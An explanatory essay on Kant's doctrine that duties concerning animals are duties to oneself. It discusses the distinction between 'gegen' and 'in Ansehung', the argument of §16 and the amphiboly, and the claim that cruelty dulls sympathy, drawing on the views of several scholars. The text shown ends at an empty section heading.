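# Kant on Animals: Duties Owed to a Being and Duties Only With Regard to It

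## What did Kant say about animals, and where?

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the German philosopher who tried to derive all of morality from reason, held that human beings have duties about how they treat animals but no duties to them. He gave his students in Königsberg the example of a master who shoots his dog after it has served him faithfully and grown too old to work. On Kant's view, the master does the dog no wrong, because he owed it nothing. He still acts badly, because he damages in himself the humanity that he ought to show to other people.

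The doctrine fills only a few pages of Kant's work, and philosophers have argued over it since Arthur Schopenhauer attacked it in 1840. It depends on the difference between two German phrases. A duty *gegen* a being, or to it, is one we owe to that being, so breaking the duty wrongs the being. A duty *in Ansehung* of a being, or with regard to it, concerns how we treat that being, but we owe the duty to someone else. Someone who borrows a neighbour's bicycle has a duty with regard to the bicycle, such as keeping it out of the rain, but owes that duty to the neighbour. Kant gave dogs roughly the same status as the bicycle, although he knew that dogs suffer. Baranzke (2004), in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, points out that Kant rejected Descartes's picture of animals as machines and described them as having sensation and choice.

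### Persons, things and kinds of duty

Kant's reasons draw on the vocabulary of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the short book that lays the foundations of his ethics. There he describes a will as the capacity to act on principles that one consciously holds. A hungry dog goes for the meat, but a hungry person can ask whether it is hers to take, and leave it. The moral law is what reason requires of a will like hers, namely that she act only on a principle she could at the same time will everyone to follow. A man who borrows money on a promise he knows he cannot keep fails this test, since if everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and his own would get him nothing.

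For Kant, whether this law binds a being depends on whether the being can grasp it, not on whether the being is human. In the preface to *Groundlaying toward the Metaphysics of Morals*, in Orr's translation, he insists that the command not to lie also binds other rational beings, if there are any.

Kant distinguishes persons from things at 4:428. (Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the Prussian Academy of Sciences edition, begun in the early 1900s, and the standard English translations carry the same numbers. Volume 4 contains the *Groundwork*, volume 5 the *Critique of Practical Reason*, volume 6 the *Metaphysics of Morals*, and volume 27 his students' notes on his ethics lectures.) Kant argues there that most of what we value has worth only because somebody wants it or can use it, but that a rational being is an end in itself, meaning that its worth does not depend on its usefulness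 to anyone. He calls rational beings persons, and he calls beings without reason things, which have worth only as means. Animals are things on this division.

From here he reaches the Formula of Humanity, a version of the moral law that requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. As Korsgaard explains in *Fellow Creatures*, Kant identifies "humanity" with our rational nature, so the formula protects a capacity and not a species. Broadie and Pybus (1974), in *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, point out that if only persons are ends in themselves, then it is morally permissible to use any other being merely as a means. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* Kant adds that horses and dogs can awaken love in us, and a beast of prey fear, but that we can respect only persons (5:76).

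He also presented the division as a story in a 1786 essay on the beginnings of human history. In it, a human being tells a sheep that nature gave it its pelt for human use, not for its own. Korsgaard stresses that, in Kant's telling, people discover that they need not treat animals as ends at the same moment they discover that they must treat one another as ends.

Kant divides duties into duties to oneself and duties to others, and also into perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty forbids or requires something definite and allows no exception for the sake of what we want. An imperfect duty sets us a goal and leaves us latitude in how and how far to pursue it. The *Groundwork* gives an example of each combination. Not killing oneself to escape misery is a perfect duty to oneself, and not making false promises is a perfect duty to others. Developing one's talents is an imperfect duty to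 oneself, and helping people in need is an imperfect duty to others.

Kant finally classed our duties regarding animals as duties to oneself. He held that we cannot owe duties to animals, because only a being with a will of its own can bind us. Duties to oneself look odd to many modern readers, who tend to think of morality as a matter between people, but Kant thought all other duties depended on them. Baranzke quotes his argument that if there were no duties to oneself there would be no duties at all, because I can recognise an obligation to others only by binding myself, through a law that comes from my own reason.

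### The lecture notes and the *Doctrine of Virtue*

Kant's two main discussions of the treatment of animals are a lecture that survives only in students' notes (27:458–460) and a short passage in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second half of the *Metaphysics of Morals* of 1797 (6:442–443). They differ in date, authority and one point of doctrine.

Scholars usually cite the lecture from the notes that carry the name of Georg Ludwig Collins. His copy is dated 1784, when he attended the university, and that date has misled many people. Timmermann and Walschots (2021), in *Kant's Lectures on Ethics*, explain that the copy is one of thirteen manuscripts that go back to a single lost original, which recorded lectures from the 1770s. They judge the best of the thirteen to be the copy with the name of Johann Friedrich Kaehler, who heard Kant's moral philosophy course in the winter of 1777–78. Louis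 Infield's English translation, published as Kant's *Lectures on Ethics* (1930), is based on another of the thirteen, the notebook of a theology student named Brauer. A copyist seems to have written out this notebook from the notes of someone who attended the lectures and sometimes misheard them. In the passage on animals, Kant recommends William Hogarth's engravings on cruelty, but the notebook gives Hogarth's name as "Argasti".

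Kant never authorised any of these notes, and according to Camenzind's *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn* (2021), he was sceptical about student notes in general. The notes also need careful reading because university rules obliged Kant to teach from an approved textbook. He used two by Alexander Baumgarten and followed their order of topics. He lectured on animals only because Baumgarten had a chapter on duties to beings below and above us, meaning animals and spirits. Kant opens by contradicting Baumgarten, saying that we have no direct duties to animals. The lecture also predates the theory that should support it. Timmermann and Walschots find no mention of perfect and imperfect duties in the Kaehler notes, and no sign yet of the idea that moral principles get their authority from our own will.

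Kant wrote and published the 1797 passage himself, so it has none of these problems. Baranzke calls it Kant's only published text on the ethics of animals, which is right if we leave out passing remarks like the one about the sheep. It belongs to an "Episodic Section" (§§16–18) whose title names the mistake of taking a duty to oneself for a duty to other beings. In §16 Kant states that human beings have duties only to human beings. He applies this to plants and minerals and then to animals in §17, and to God in §18. In a widely quoted sentence in §17, he argues that cruelty to animals dulls our sympathy with their suffering and so weakens a natural disposition that is "very serviceable to morality in one's relations with other people" (6:443).

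In the lecture, Kant tells his students that our duties concerning animals are "merely indirect duties towards humanity", and elsewhere in the Collins notes they are duties to "other people" (27:413). In 1797 he says we owe them to ourselves. Gratitude to an old horse or dog, taken as a direct duty, "is always only a duty of the human being to himself".

Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, suspects that the note-taker made a mistake. He thinks Kant probably said in the lecture what he later wrote, that these are duties to the self, and he points to another slip close by, where the notes have "duties to animals" although Kant's own term is "with regard to". Müller (2022), in *Kantianism for Animals*, likewise treats the mention of other people as a technical error. They may be right about the terminology, and the agreement of thirteen copies is no evidence against them, since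 the copies share one source. But another passage in the lecture suggests that Kant's view did change. Just after discussing animals, he turns to lifeless things and says that nobody should spoil the beauty of nature, because someone else may still have a use for it. A man need not consider the thing itself, but he ought to consider his neighbour. Guyer (1991), in *Kant on Duties Regarding Nature*, calls this a typical conception of the time. By 1797 Kant instead argues that wanton destruction of beautiful plants and minerals is wrong because it damages the destroyer's own capacity to value something without wanting to use it, which he thinks morality needs. One misheard phrase could not produce that change. Most likely, Kant already recognised in the lecture the damage a person does to himself, as the case of the dog shows, and decided only later that the person owes it to himself to avoid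 that damage.

So where the two texts conflict, the published one decides. The lecture is still worth having for its examples.

Kant put the published passage at the end of his treatment of *perfect* duties to oneself. Baranzke argues that he would have listed the ban on cruelty among duties to others if it were there for other people's benefit, and among the imperfect duties to oneself if it were there for self-improvement. Müller, however, derives the duty from the goal of one's own moral perfection, which Kant counts as an imperfect duty. Kant's stated reason, that cruelty wears away a useful disposition, sounds more like Müller's version. The placement does not refute Müller, because a ban on wrecking something in oneself can be strict even where the duty to improve it leaves room for choice. It does show that Kant did not regard cruelty to animals as a minor failing.

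### Two meanings of "indirect duty"

Most writers on animal ethics call Kant's position an "indirect duty view". The label comes from Tom Regan, the American philosopher who wrote *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He uses "indirect duty" to mean a duty that we owe to someone other than its main beneficiary. Müller illustrates this with a babysitter who has promised the parents to look after their child. The child benefits, but the babysitter owes it to the parents to keep her promise. Kant's duties with regard to animals clearly fit this description.

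Kant himself usually used "indirect duty" differently, for an act or aim that is not a duty in its own right but that we ought to take up because, in the circumstances, it is a means to fulfilling one. In Timmermann's example, I owe you money and can pay you here and now only by cheque, so I have an indirect duty to write one. If I also have cash on me, I have an indirect duty to use one or the other. Settling the debt is morally good, but there is nothing good about writing cheques as such. Kant's own instances, which Timmermann lists, include looking after one's happiness (4:399) and acquiring wealth (6:388). Kant does not think we have a duty to be happy or rich, but he thinks we have a reason to avoid misery and poverty because they tempt people to neglect their duties.

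If kindness to animals is an indirect duty in this second sense, it is a means to our moral health, as a cheque is a means of paying a debt. Timmermann concludes that, on Kant's account, treating animals decently is a mere means to taking care of oneself morally and is "as such devoid of moral value". He therefore criticises two other Kant scholars, Onora O'Neill and Lara Denis, for taking Kant's duties regarding animals to be genuine duties, when in his view they are "'duties' only in a manner of speaking".

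Kant's wording leaves this less settled than Timmermann suggests. In §17 he says outright that we have a duty to refrain from cruelty to animals. He uses the word "indirectly" a little later, about gratitude to the old horse or dog, and Müller reads it there in something like Regan's sense, as a remark about whom we owe the duty to. Kant uses the phrase "indirect duty" for sympathy at 6:457, but there he is writing about sympathy with human beings. He says we ought to cultivate compassion for people as a means to helping them, so in his own sense of the term our sympathy with a sick neighbour is as indirect as our sympathy with a sick dog. The difference is that we owe help to the neighbour but not to the dog.

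Timmermann replies to the first point by granting that if a cheque is the only way to pay, I do have a duty to write it, under the description of settling my debt. On his reading, then, the ban on cruelty is exactly as firm as the connection between cruelty and the damage it does to the cruel person. From here on, "indirect duty" has Regan's sense unless marked as Kant's.

### What Kant inherited and what he added

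Müller finds nothing original in Kant's bare idea that kindness to animals is something we owe to human beings or to God, and traces it back through Thomas Aquinas, Maimonides and Clement of Alexandria to the Stoics and, if Plutarch is right, Pythagoras. Aquinas held in the thirteenth century that God's law forbids cruelty to beasts partly so that people will not go on to be cruel to one another. Kant's terms also had earlier sources. The division between persons and things comes from Roman law, as Camenzind notes, and Baranzke credits the seventeenth-century natural lawyers Samuel Pufendorf and Christian Thomasius with making the contrast between "towards" and "with regard to" common.

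Müller counts two additions as Kant's own. In 1797 Kant held that we owe duties regarding animals to ourselves, rather than to God or other people, and he explained why it does not feel that way. Most people who keep an old horse on good pasture think they owe it to the horse. Kant calls this mistake an *amphiboly*. Müller takes him to mean a confusion about the form of a duty but not its content, which persists after someone has pointed it out, much as a stick half in water still looks bent. The horse's owner is right about what he should do and wrong only about whom he owes it to. Aquinas had no such explanation and could only contradict him. Müller, who wants a Kantian ethics that includes duties to animals, credits Kant with at least trying to explain the owner's experience, but objects that Kant still cannot accept that experience on its own terms.

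## Why does Kant think we can owe duties only to persons?

A man who keeps his old horse on good pasture may think he owes it to the horse. Kant's case against him takes up a single paragraph, §16 of the *Doctrine of Virtue* (6:442). Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. A duty to a subject is moral constraint by that subject's will.
2. So a being to whom I owe a duty must be a person, because only a person has a will that can constrain me morally.
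3. When I fulfil a duty to someone, I work towards an end that he wills, and I can do this only if both of us exist and stand in some relation to each other.
4. So I must be able to encounter this person in experience. It is not enough that I can think of him.
5. Human beings are the only beings capable of obligation that we know from experience.
6. So human beings have duties only to human beings, meaning themselves and one another.

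Step 1 is a definition, and almost all of the argument depends on it. A duty to someone need not involve a demand from them. A lender who has forgotten a loan demands nothing, but the borrower still owes her the money. Müller, in *Kantianism for Animals*, takes Kant to mean that her will constrains the borrower under a moral law they share. The borrower can see by his own reason that he must repay, and her reason has the same standing as his in laying down that law. A dog that whines at the door may give its master a motive to open it, but on Kant's definition it cannot put him under an obligation, because the dog has no share in a law that applies to them both.

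In step 5 Kant speaks of obligation as "active or passive". A being capable of active obligation can bind others, and a being capable of passive obligation can come under a duty itself. Baranzke argues that for Kant the two always go together, and that he reached this view by thinking about duties to oneself. Such duties look paradoxical, since if I bind myself, I can apparently release myself whenever I like. Kant answers by regarding the same human being in two ways, as a rational being who lays down the law and as a natural creature, endowed with reason, who has to obey it. Each of us finds both aspects in himself. Baranzke adds that we then assume both in every other human being, even in those who never act as moral agents, though she admits that nobody can prove this assumption from experience.

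Her admission is a problem for step 5, which seems to be an empirical claim. If experience cannot show that a newborn child is a person, it is hard to see how it could show that a chimpanzee is not. Broadie and Pybus ask what criterion we are supposed to use to recognise a rational nature, and complain that Kant merely assumes only human beings have one. The complaint is fair, but it would help only animals that might plausibly follow a moral law, and hardly anyone claims this of the horses and dogs Kant wrote about.

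The argument does not favour our species as such. The definition in step 1 implies that we owe duties only to persons, and we owe them only to human beings because we have met no other persons. We would owe duties to a non-human person as soon as we encountered one. Baranzke also quotes Kant's remark that we cannot conceive of a duty to a body, "even to a human body".

### Which beings fail which condition

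Kant then lists the other beings to whom people imagine they owe duties. Minerals, plants and animals are not persons. We conceive of God and the angels as persons, but we can never perceive them with our senses. Baranzke calls the requirement that the other party be a person the "practical" restriction, and the requirement that we meet that person in experience the "theoretical" one.

| | Is it a person? | Do we meet it in experience? | Can we owe it a duty? |
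|---|---|---|---|
| Human beings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Animals | No | Yes | No |
| Plants and minerals | No | Yes | No |
| God and angels | Yes, as we conceive of them | No | No |

Kant excludes animals for the same reason he excludes crystals. Animals can feel and choose, but this does not give them a will that can bind us. His reason in step 3, that I can owe a duty only to someone whose ends I can work towards, would not exclude animals. An old horse wants grass, and its owner can provide it. The exclusion of animals therefore rests entirely on the definition in step 1, and a reader who thinks that owing something to a being just means owing it for that being's sake has no reason to accept Kant's conclusion. Müller goes on to argue that Kant's ethics does not need the definition in step 1. Allen Wood, another Kant scholar, rejects a related premise, that every duty is owed to a person.

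We cannot owe duties to God either, but for a different reason, which Kant explains in §18. The idea of God comes entirely from our own reason, which forms it to make sense of the order in nature or to strengthen our motive to act well. The idea therefore does not give us an actual being to whom we could owe anything, since experience would first have to establish that one exists. We do have a duty of religion, which is to regard all our duties as if they were divine commands, but we owe it to ourselves.

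Kant's list of duties has no separate heading for duties to God, as older systems of ethics did. According to de Haro Romo (2019), in *La aclaración kantiana de la anfibología de los conceptos morales*, Kant keeps these duties but gives a new account of where they come from, so it is a misunderstanding to think he abolished them. De Haro Romo follows the American Kant scholar Barbara Herman, who thinks the passage widens the reach of moral obligation because Kant finds duties there that concern beings who could never be parties to an obligation.

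### What an amphiboly is

Kant calls the horse owner's mistake an "amphiboly", a term from Aristotle's work on fallacies, where it refers to an ambiguous expression. Kant had already given the term a technical use in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), where he accuses Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz of treating the things we perceive as though they were concepts. Leibniz held that if two things agree in all their properties, they are the same thing. Kant replies that this is true of concepts, but that two drops of water could match in every inner property and still be two, because they are in different places.

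Broadie and Pybus apply this technical sense to Kant's ethics. They quote his definition of a transcendental amphiboly as confusing an object of pure understanding, which we can only think, with an appearance, which we perceive. On their reading, the owner of the horse is mistaken about the horse. He perceives an animal and then credits it with a "noumenal self", Kant's term for the self that we can think but never observe and that makes us subject to the moral law.

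Müller finds this too specific. Kant never calls the moral amphiboly transcendental, and he does not explain it as a mix-up between pure understanding and appearances. Müller takes "amphiboly" as a general word for any confusion that is "stable upon reflection", so Leibniz's error is one variety and the error about duties is another. On this reading, the owner need not believe anything false about the horse.

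Müller's account of where the mistake lies is more convincing. Kant says in §16 that people mistake a duty with regard to other beings for a duty to those beings, and he does not mention any hidden self. He explains the belief in duties to God the same way, which the technical reading cannot account for, because someone who feels a duty to God has not attributed a self to a perceived thing that lacks one.

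The phrase "stable upon reflection" has less support. Müller himself introduces the idea with "presumably". Kant calls the error a misunderstanding, which a person can usually correct, and in the *Critique of Pure Reason* the remedy for an amphiboly is reflection, which means asking whether a thought comes from the senses or from the understanding. De Haro Romo builds his interpretation on that remedy. In his account, Kant keeps Leibniz's principle but confines it to concepts, where it holds. In the same way, the owner's duty survives, and reflection shows him that its source is the humanity in himself. This preserves Müller's distinction between what the duty requires and whom we owe it to, without claiming that the illusion must persist. It probably does persist in many people, since an owner could accept every step of §16 and feel the same the next time he looked at the horse, but that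 would be a fact about human psychology that Kant's argument does not need.

### Can an impossible duty seem real?

Müller thinks Kant contradicts himself in the amphiboly. Broadie and Pybus note that when Kant says we cannot owe duties to animals, this is "a logical 'cannot'". Given what "duty to" means, a duty to a being without reason is a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor. Yet Kant also says that people seem to have such duties. Müller objects that nothing can seem to be the case unless we can make sense of it. A square viewed from an angle can look like a trapezoid, but it cannot look like a four-sided triangle. So when Kant explains away our sense of owing something to a horse, he has to treat such a duty as intelligible, although his own argument implies that it is not. Müller calls this the intelligibility objection and regards it as the real structural flaw in Kant's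 position.

Müller discusses two replies, the first of which he credits to Timmermann. On this reply, a duty to a *non-rational* being makes no sense, but a duty to a creature with fur or feathers does, as long as we think of the creature as rational. The horse's owner would then be imagining something coherent but false. Müller answers that ordinary people would then be making two mistakes, one about whom they owe the duty to and another about what animals are. People may well insist that they don't think of an animal as rational when they feel obligated to it, and he says the same of himself.

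Timmermann's reply resembles Broadie and Pybus's reading, since both trace the error to a false belief about the animal. A milder version of this view may be possible. Sargentis (2024), in *Kant on our duties regarding animals*, defends the indirect duty view as an interpretation of Kant and links the amphiboly to the analogies between animals and humans that Kant draws in his lectures. Sargentis argues that these analogies seem to favour the animals but actually cause the confusion. If so, the owner need not believe that his horse can reason. He has seen its years of faithful work and responds as he would to a farmhand's. Müller's report of his own thoughts would not count against this, because a resemblance can influence people who would deny relying on it.

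The second reply is that our feelings of obligation need not be coherent. Something may vaguely strike us as a duty even though the thought of it proves incoherent when we examine it. Müller answers that ordinary people would then have no coherent moral feelings at all, and that this would undermine the trust in such feelings that Kant meant to strengthen.

This second reply seems to defeat the charge of contradiction. The contradictions in Müller's examples are obvious, but when a contradiction is harder to see, impossible things can seem real for a long time. People kept announcing that they had squared the circle with ruler and compass, which mathematicians proved impossible in 1882. Similarly, the drawing of the Penrose triangle appears to show a solid object made of three straight beams that meet at right angles, though no such object could exist. If Kant is right, the contradiction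 in "a duty to a horse" is visible only to someone who accepts his definition of a duty to someone, and the horse's owner has probably never heard of that definition.

The part of Müller's objection that still stands is that Kant's view conflicts with ordinary moral thinking. Kant believed that his theory set out what ordinary people already think, and Broadie and Pybus reject the theory largely because they find it so far from ordinary views about animals. Sargentis also sees a possible contradiction here, and interprets Kant's solution as a result of his commitment to critical thinking. How serious the conflict is depends on what Kant trusted ordinary people to know. If he trusted them to know only what they ought to do, the owner is right about what he should do and wrong only about whom he owes it to. That mistake would still matter to the owner, because he was acting for the horse's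 sake.

Müller recommends that Kantians stop using the amphiboly for any being that is not a finite rational one, which covers plants, lifeless nature and God as well as animals. He thinks they would lose little. He doubts that people feel obligated to crystals, and he suggests that believers who feel bound to God think of him as the authority they answer to rather than as someone to whom they owe a duty. However, Kantians do not need to make this concession for God. Kant excludes God because we never meet him in experience, not because he lacks the kind of will that could bind us. A duty to God is therefore intelligible in the sense Müller requires. It lacks only a second party we could encounter, so a believer can still mistake a duty to himself for a duty to God.

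### From "cannot bind us" to "mere means"

If the argument at 6:442 is sound, it shows that we cannot owe a duty to a horse, but it does not settle whether we may use the horse merely as a means. In the *Groundwork*, twelve years earlier, Kant had argued on other grounds that we may.

The two claims are easy to confuse because Kant defends both by appealing to autonomy, the capacity of a rational will to give itself the moral law. Camenzind distinguishes three roles that autonomy plays in Kant's ethics. It is the foundation of morality. It gives rational beings dignity, a worth that others must respect. It also qualifies a being for equal membership in what Kant calls the kingdom of ends, a community of rational beings who make its laws together and live under them. Kant's argument that duties hold only between persons concerns membership. To show that animals are mere means, he would have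 to show that they lack worth of their own, which is a question about dignity.

Camenzind illustrates the gap with a comparison from Kant's political philosophy. Kant distinguished active citizens, who help make the law, from passive citizens, who do not because they depend on others. He counted women, children, apprentices and house servants as passive. Yet the law that active citizens make also protects passive citizens. The fact that active citizens legislate for one another does not imply that a servant has only instrumental value for them, or that they may treat her as a mere tool. Camenzind concludes that the fact that animals take no part in moral legislation does not imply this about them either. He also objects that if only fellow legislators could bind us, active citizens would owe nothing to women, children and servants, and would only have duties to one another regarding these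 groups.

The obvious defence of Kant is that the servant is a person. Kant denied her a vote, but he held that passive citizens keep their freedom and equality as human beings, and because she has dignity, others may not use her as a tool. On this view, a horse has no such dignity. Camenzind partly concedes the difference when he criticises Kant for excluding women and servants from legislation even though they meet the criteria for taking part in it.

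So the comparison does not show that animals have any protection of their own. But the defender's answer supports Camenzind's point, because the defender had to appeal to the servant's dignity and now needs an argument that horses have none. The defender cannot use the claim that we cannot owe horses duties as that argument. Camenzind says Kant needs two further arguments, one showing that everything except autonomous beings has only instrumental value, and another showing that autonomous beings have a right to treat the rest as mere means.

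Kant does offer an argument for the claim about value, at 4:427–429, where he looks for something with absolute worth by elimination. He rules out the objects of our desires, because they have worth only as long as we desire them, then the desires themselves, and then beings without reason, which leaves rational beings. Camenzind objects that Kant gives no further justification for eliminating animals, and that even if persons do have absolute worth, it does not follow that everything else has worth only *for* persons. A horse's life can go well or badly for the horse even if nobody takes an interest in it. This seems right, and a Kantian who wants the conclusion has to explain why that kind of welfare is not a worth of its own.

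Kant offers even less support for a right to use animals. In the essay about the sheep, human beings notice that they differ from the animals and conclude that they may use them. Camenzind points out that the difference alone does not support this conclusion. People who discovered that only they could reason might just as well have decided to look after the other animals, or to leave them alone.

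Broadie and Pybus argue that the universal-law test would not protect animals. They find no contradiction in willing that everyone adopt the principle of always treating animals as if they could not suffer. So within Kant's system, they argue, any limit on how we use animals has to come from our duties to persons.

Such a limit can still be strict. Baranzke argues that, for Kant, a being can matter morally even if it has no power to bind us. She compares animals' needs with human ones, since a human body cannot bind anyone either. When I help a neighbour who has broken her leg, my duty is about the injury, but I owe it to her. A duty can also be about a horse's lameness, but I owe that duty to myself. The phrase "with regard to" therefore need not mark something as trivial, and Kant uses the same structure elsewhere. De Haro Romo cites the Kant scholar Robert Johnson, who observes that in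 the *Doctrine of Virtue* the duty not to lie is a duty to oneself, although it is mostly a duty with regard to other people.

Camenzind thinks this kind of defence makes Kant sound closer to modern animal ethics than he was. On Kant's view an animal's interests have no moral weight of their own, so they cannot outweigh a human interest. Baranzke could agree, since she is concerned with how seriously we must take our duties regarding animals. Camenzind is asking whether an animal's pain is itself a reason to stop hurting it, and for Kant it is not.

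## What, on Kant's view, is wrong with cruelty to animals?

Since an animal's pain does not, for Kant, count as a reason to stop hurting it, he has to find the reason in the person who inflicts the pain. He does so in the sentence of §17 on how cruelty dulls sympathy (6:443), which needs five claims:

1. People who see an animal suffer ordinarily feel with it.
2. Cruelty to animals dulls this feeling.
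3. Feeling for animals and feeling for people belong to one natural predisposition, so whatever dulls the one weakens the other.
4. This predisposition makes it easier to do our duty to people.
5. We owe it to ourselves to keep such predispositions in working order.

The first four of these claims describe human psychology, and only the last is about duty. Most of the dispute over the passage is about how much Kant's argument depends on the first four.

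### How cruelty does its damage

Sympathy, in Kant's sense, is pleasure at another's joy and pain at another's suffering (6:456). Müller explains that it does not involve copying the other's state. If I sympathise with a friend who has a toothache, I am troubled because she is in pain, but my own teeth don't hurt, and I need not imagine that they do. This makes the first claim easier to accept than it might seem, coming from a philosopher who thought animals had no reason. I can feel for a horse just by seeing that it is in pain, without knowing what its life is like from the inside.

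Müller describes the capacity as two connections, one from seeing the suffering to feeling troubled by it, and the other from feeling troubled to intending to help. A carter with a healthy capacity notices that his horse is limping, is troubled by it, and intends to unhitch the horse.

People can damage this capacity in different ways. The worst offender hurts animals for fun, because he teaches himself to enjoy what ought to trouble him. Another person may take no pleasure in the horse's limp but be so used to it that he feels nothing when he sees it. Kant draws a similar contrast among attitudes to human beings in §26, where he calls a man who is happy only when others fare badly an enemy of mankind, and a man who doesn't care how they fare merely selfish. Müller adds a subtler case, in which the carter still minds but drives on every time, until minding no longer leads to anything. He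 thinks Kant can plausibly forbid this too. This extends Kant's sentence, which covers only the dulling of the feeling, but the extension is natural, since a feeling that never led to help would do little for morality.

Kant values sympathy as an aid to duty, although a person can do his duty without it and it does not make an action good. In the *Groundwork* he describes a man so weighed down by grief that other people's troubles no longer move him, who helps them anyway because he ought to. Kant thinks the man's action has moral worth only once he acts without any inclination. But Kant also knew that most people, most of the time, are not like the grieving man at his best, and sympathy makes it easier for them to do what duty requires.

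### Why this breaches a duty to oneself

In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, Kant says everyone has a duty to adopt two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others. One's own perfection includes moral perfection, which §21 describes as trying to do our duty because it is our duty, without needing other incentives, and trying to fulfil all our duties. Someone who has erased his capacity for sympathy has made it harder for himself to fulfil all his duties, an aim he owes it to himself to pursue.

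In §22 Kant says that the duty of moral perfection is strict in its quality and, because human nature is frail, wide only in its degree. Everyone has to strive for perfection, though nobody has to reach it in this life. This fits his decision to put the ban on cruelty among the perfect duties to oneself, since a man who deliberately weakens his own sympathy is moving away from moral perfection.

Zanchet (2022), in *Sobre os animais*, also derives the duty regarding animals from moral perfection, which is a duty to oneself. She calls the duty regarding animals "parasitical" on that duty but denies that this makes it a lesser one. She reports Kant's view in the lectures that a man who wrongs others loses worth in a particular respect, while a man who violates his duties to himself loses his inner worth altogether (27:344). Kant therefore ranks duties to oneself above duties to others, so classing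 the duty regarding animals among them does not demote it.

BBAW (2018), the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences, compares the German wording of the 1797 edition with that of the second edition of 1803. In 1797 Kant wrote, literally, that the *duty to refrain* from cruel treatment is opposed to a human being's duty to himself, which is the reverse of what he meant. The 1803 edition drops the words "duty to refrain", so that cruel treatment itself is opposed to that duty. Those words were part of the case against Timmermann, who thinks duties regarding animals are duties only in a manner of speaking, and the case is slightly weaker if they appear only in a faulty sentence. But it doesn't rest on them alone, since in both editions Kant plainly means that cruelty violates a duty.

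### Worse than smashing crystals

Just before the sentence on cruelty, Kant condemns the wanton destruction of crystals and plants because it weakens the destroyer's capacity to love something without intending to use it. He then says that cruelty to animals is "far more intimately opposed" to the same duty, but he doesn't explain why.

Kant must think cruelty is worse than destroying crystals because of the feeling it damages, rather than how thoroughly it damages it, since he uses almost the same verbs for both. Destroying crystals "weakens or uproots" a person's love of beauty, and cruelty weakens his sympathy and uproots it little by little. Kant says the love of beauty is not moral by itself but promotes morality or at least prepares the way for it. Someone who can admire a crystal without wanting to sell it has practised valuing something apart from its usefulness, as he must also value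 persons. But a crystal has no joys or pains, so admiring it does not train anyone to notice them. Sympathy is much closer to what morality requires because it is already a response to another being's suffering, and Kant wants us to respond in the same way when a neighbour is in trouble. Cruelty may also differ in a way Kant doesn't mention, because a man who beats a dog has to ignore its howling, whereas a man who smashes a crystal has only his taste to overcome.

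Timmermann finds it curious that Kant's examples of lifeless things are always products of nature rather than artefacts. One explanation he considers is that destroying an artefact does no psychological harm. If that is right, it supports reading all of §17 as forbidding the destruction of a thing only where destroying it would damage something in the destroyer.

### The duty to seek out suffering

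For Kant, maintaining sympathy requires exercising it as well as not abusing it. In §35 (6:457), he makes cultivating compassion an indirect duty, in his own sense of the term, and says how to do it. We should seek out the places where poor people live rather than avoid them, and we should not shun sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare ourselves painful feelings.

Kant doesn't want people to seek suffering for its own sake. A few lines earlier he argues that if a friend is in pain and I cannot help him, letting his pain infect me makes two people suffer instead of one, and that there can be no duty to increase the evils in the world. This fits the two connections in Müller's account. We visit the debtors' prison so that the sight will move us and being moved will lead us to help.

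Scholars disagree about which duty the cultivated feelings serve. Müller thinks it is beneficence. Cultivating sympathy enables us to act on it, which is a means of making others happy, so he calls the duty of cultivation "doubly indirect". Schoenecker, in *Sympathie als praktische Teilnehmung*, argues that the feelings serve a separate duty, to take an active part in what happens to others, and that they allow us to fulfil it when moral motivation alone is not strong enough. He also argues that Kant tells us to cultivate the natural, untutored feeling, not one that reason has already shaped.

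This last claim of Schoenecker's is the one that matters for animals, and it helps Kant. The feelings that reason has shaped depend on people's ability and will to share their feelings with one another, and a horse cannot take part in that. If these were the feelings Kant wanted us to protect, it would be hard to see how beating a horse could damage them. But a horse can arouse the natural feeling, and the predisposition that cruelty wears away in §17 is also natural.

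Kant's examples in §35 all concern people. With animals he puts more emphasis on gratitude. A man who acts on his gratitude to his old dog strengthens his capacity to be grateful. But if one predisposition covers both animals and people, as the third claim requires, Kant has no obvious reason to stop at gratitude. Someone who takes care never to find out how the cart horses in his street live is avoiding them as Kant tells us not to avoid the sick and the poor. Kant never draws this conclusion, which would have been demanding in eighteenth-century Königsberg.

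The positive duty to cultivate sympathy also explains why cruelty is wrong even for a man who has no sympathy left. Cruelty can't weaken a feeling he no longer has, but he still has a duty to rebuild it, and every further cruelty works against that. The exception is someone who never had the capacity for sympathy and could not acquire it, to whom Kant's argument gives no reason to spare a dog.

### The hardened man and the damaged man

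In the lecture, Kant says more simply that "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men" (27:459). The Hogarth engravings he recommended to his students illustrate this. *Brutalisation Argument*, from the German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences (DRZE), summarises their plot, in which Tom Nero begins by tormenting animals, becomes a murderer, and is cut up in a crude anatomy lesson after his execution. It calls the reasoning behind such stories the brutalisation argument, and adds that Kant's position seems to include more than the claim that a man who is cruel to animals endangers other people.

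Kant's two versions differ in what would make them false. A castaway might amuse himself by maiming the goats on his island and die there without ever meeting another human being. If cruelty is wrong because it makes men hard towards people, his would have been harmless, though nobody could have known that in advance. On the published version, he would have done wrong whether or not a ship ever came, because he ruined something in himself that he had a duty to keep.

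If the castaway returns home and treats everyone correctly for the rest of his life, the lecture's prediction fails in his case. He does his duty without feeling anything for them, like the grieving man in the *Groundwork*. The published argument survives because its fourth claim is only that sympathy makes our duties to people easier to fulfil, not that people who lose it will break them. Although the castaway has met his duties to others, he has still breached a duty to himself.

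The contrast between the texts is imperfect, since the old dog example shows that Kant already had both thoughts in the lecture. The heading of the Episodic Section also changed between editions to include duties to other human beings. In 1797 it described the error as mistaking a duty to oneself for a duty to others, and in 1803 as mistaking a duty to oneself *or to other human beings* for a duty to other beings. §17 did not change in this respect.

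### Does the published argument still depend on psychology?

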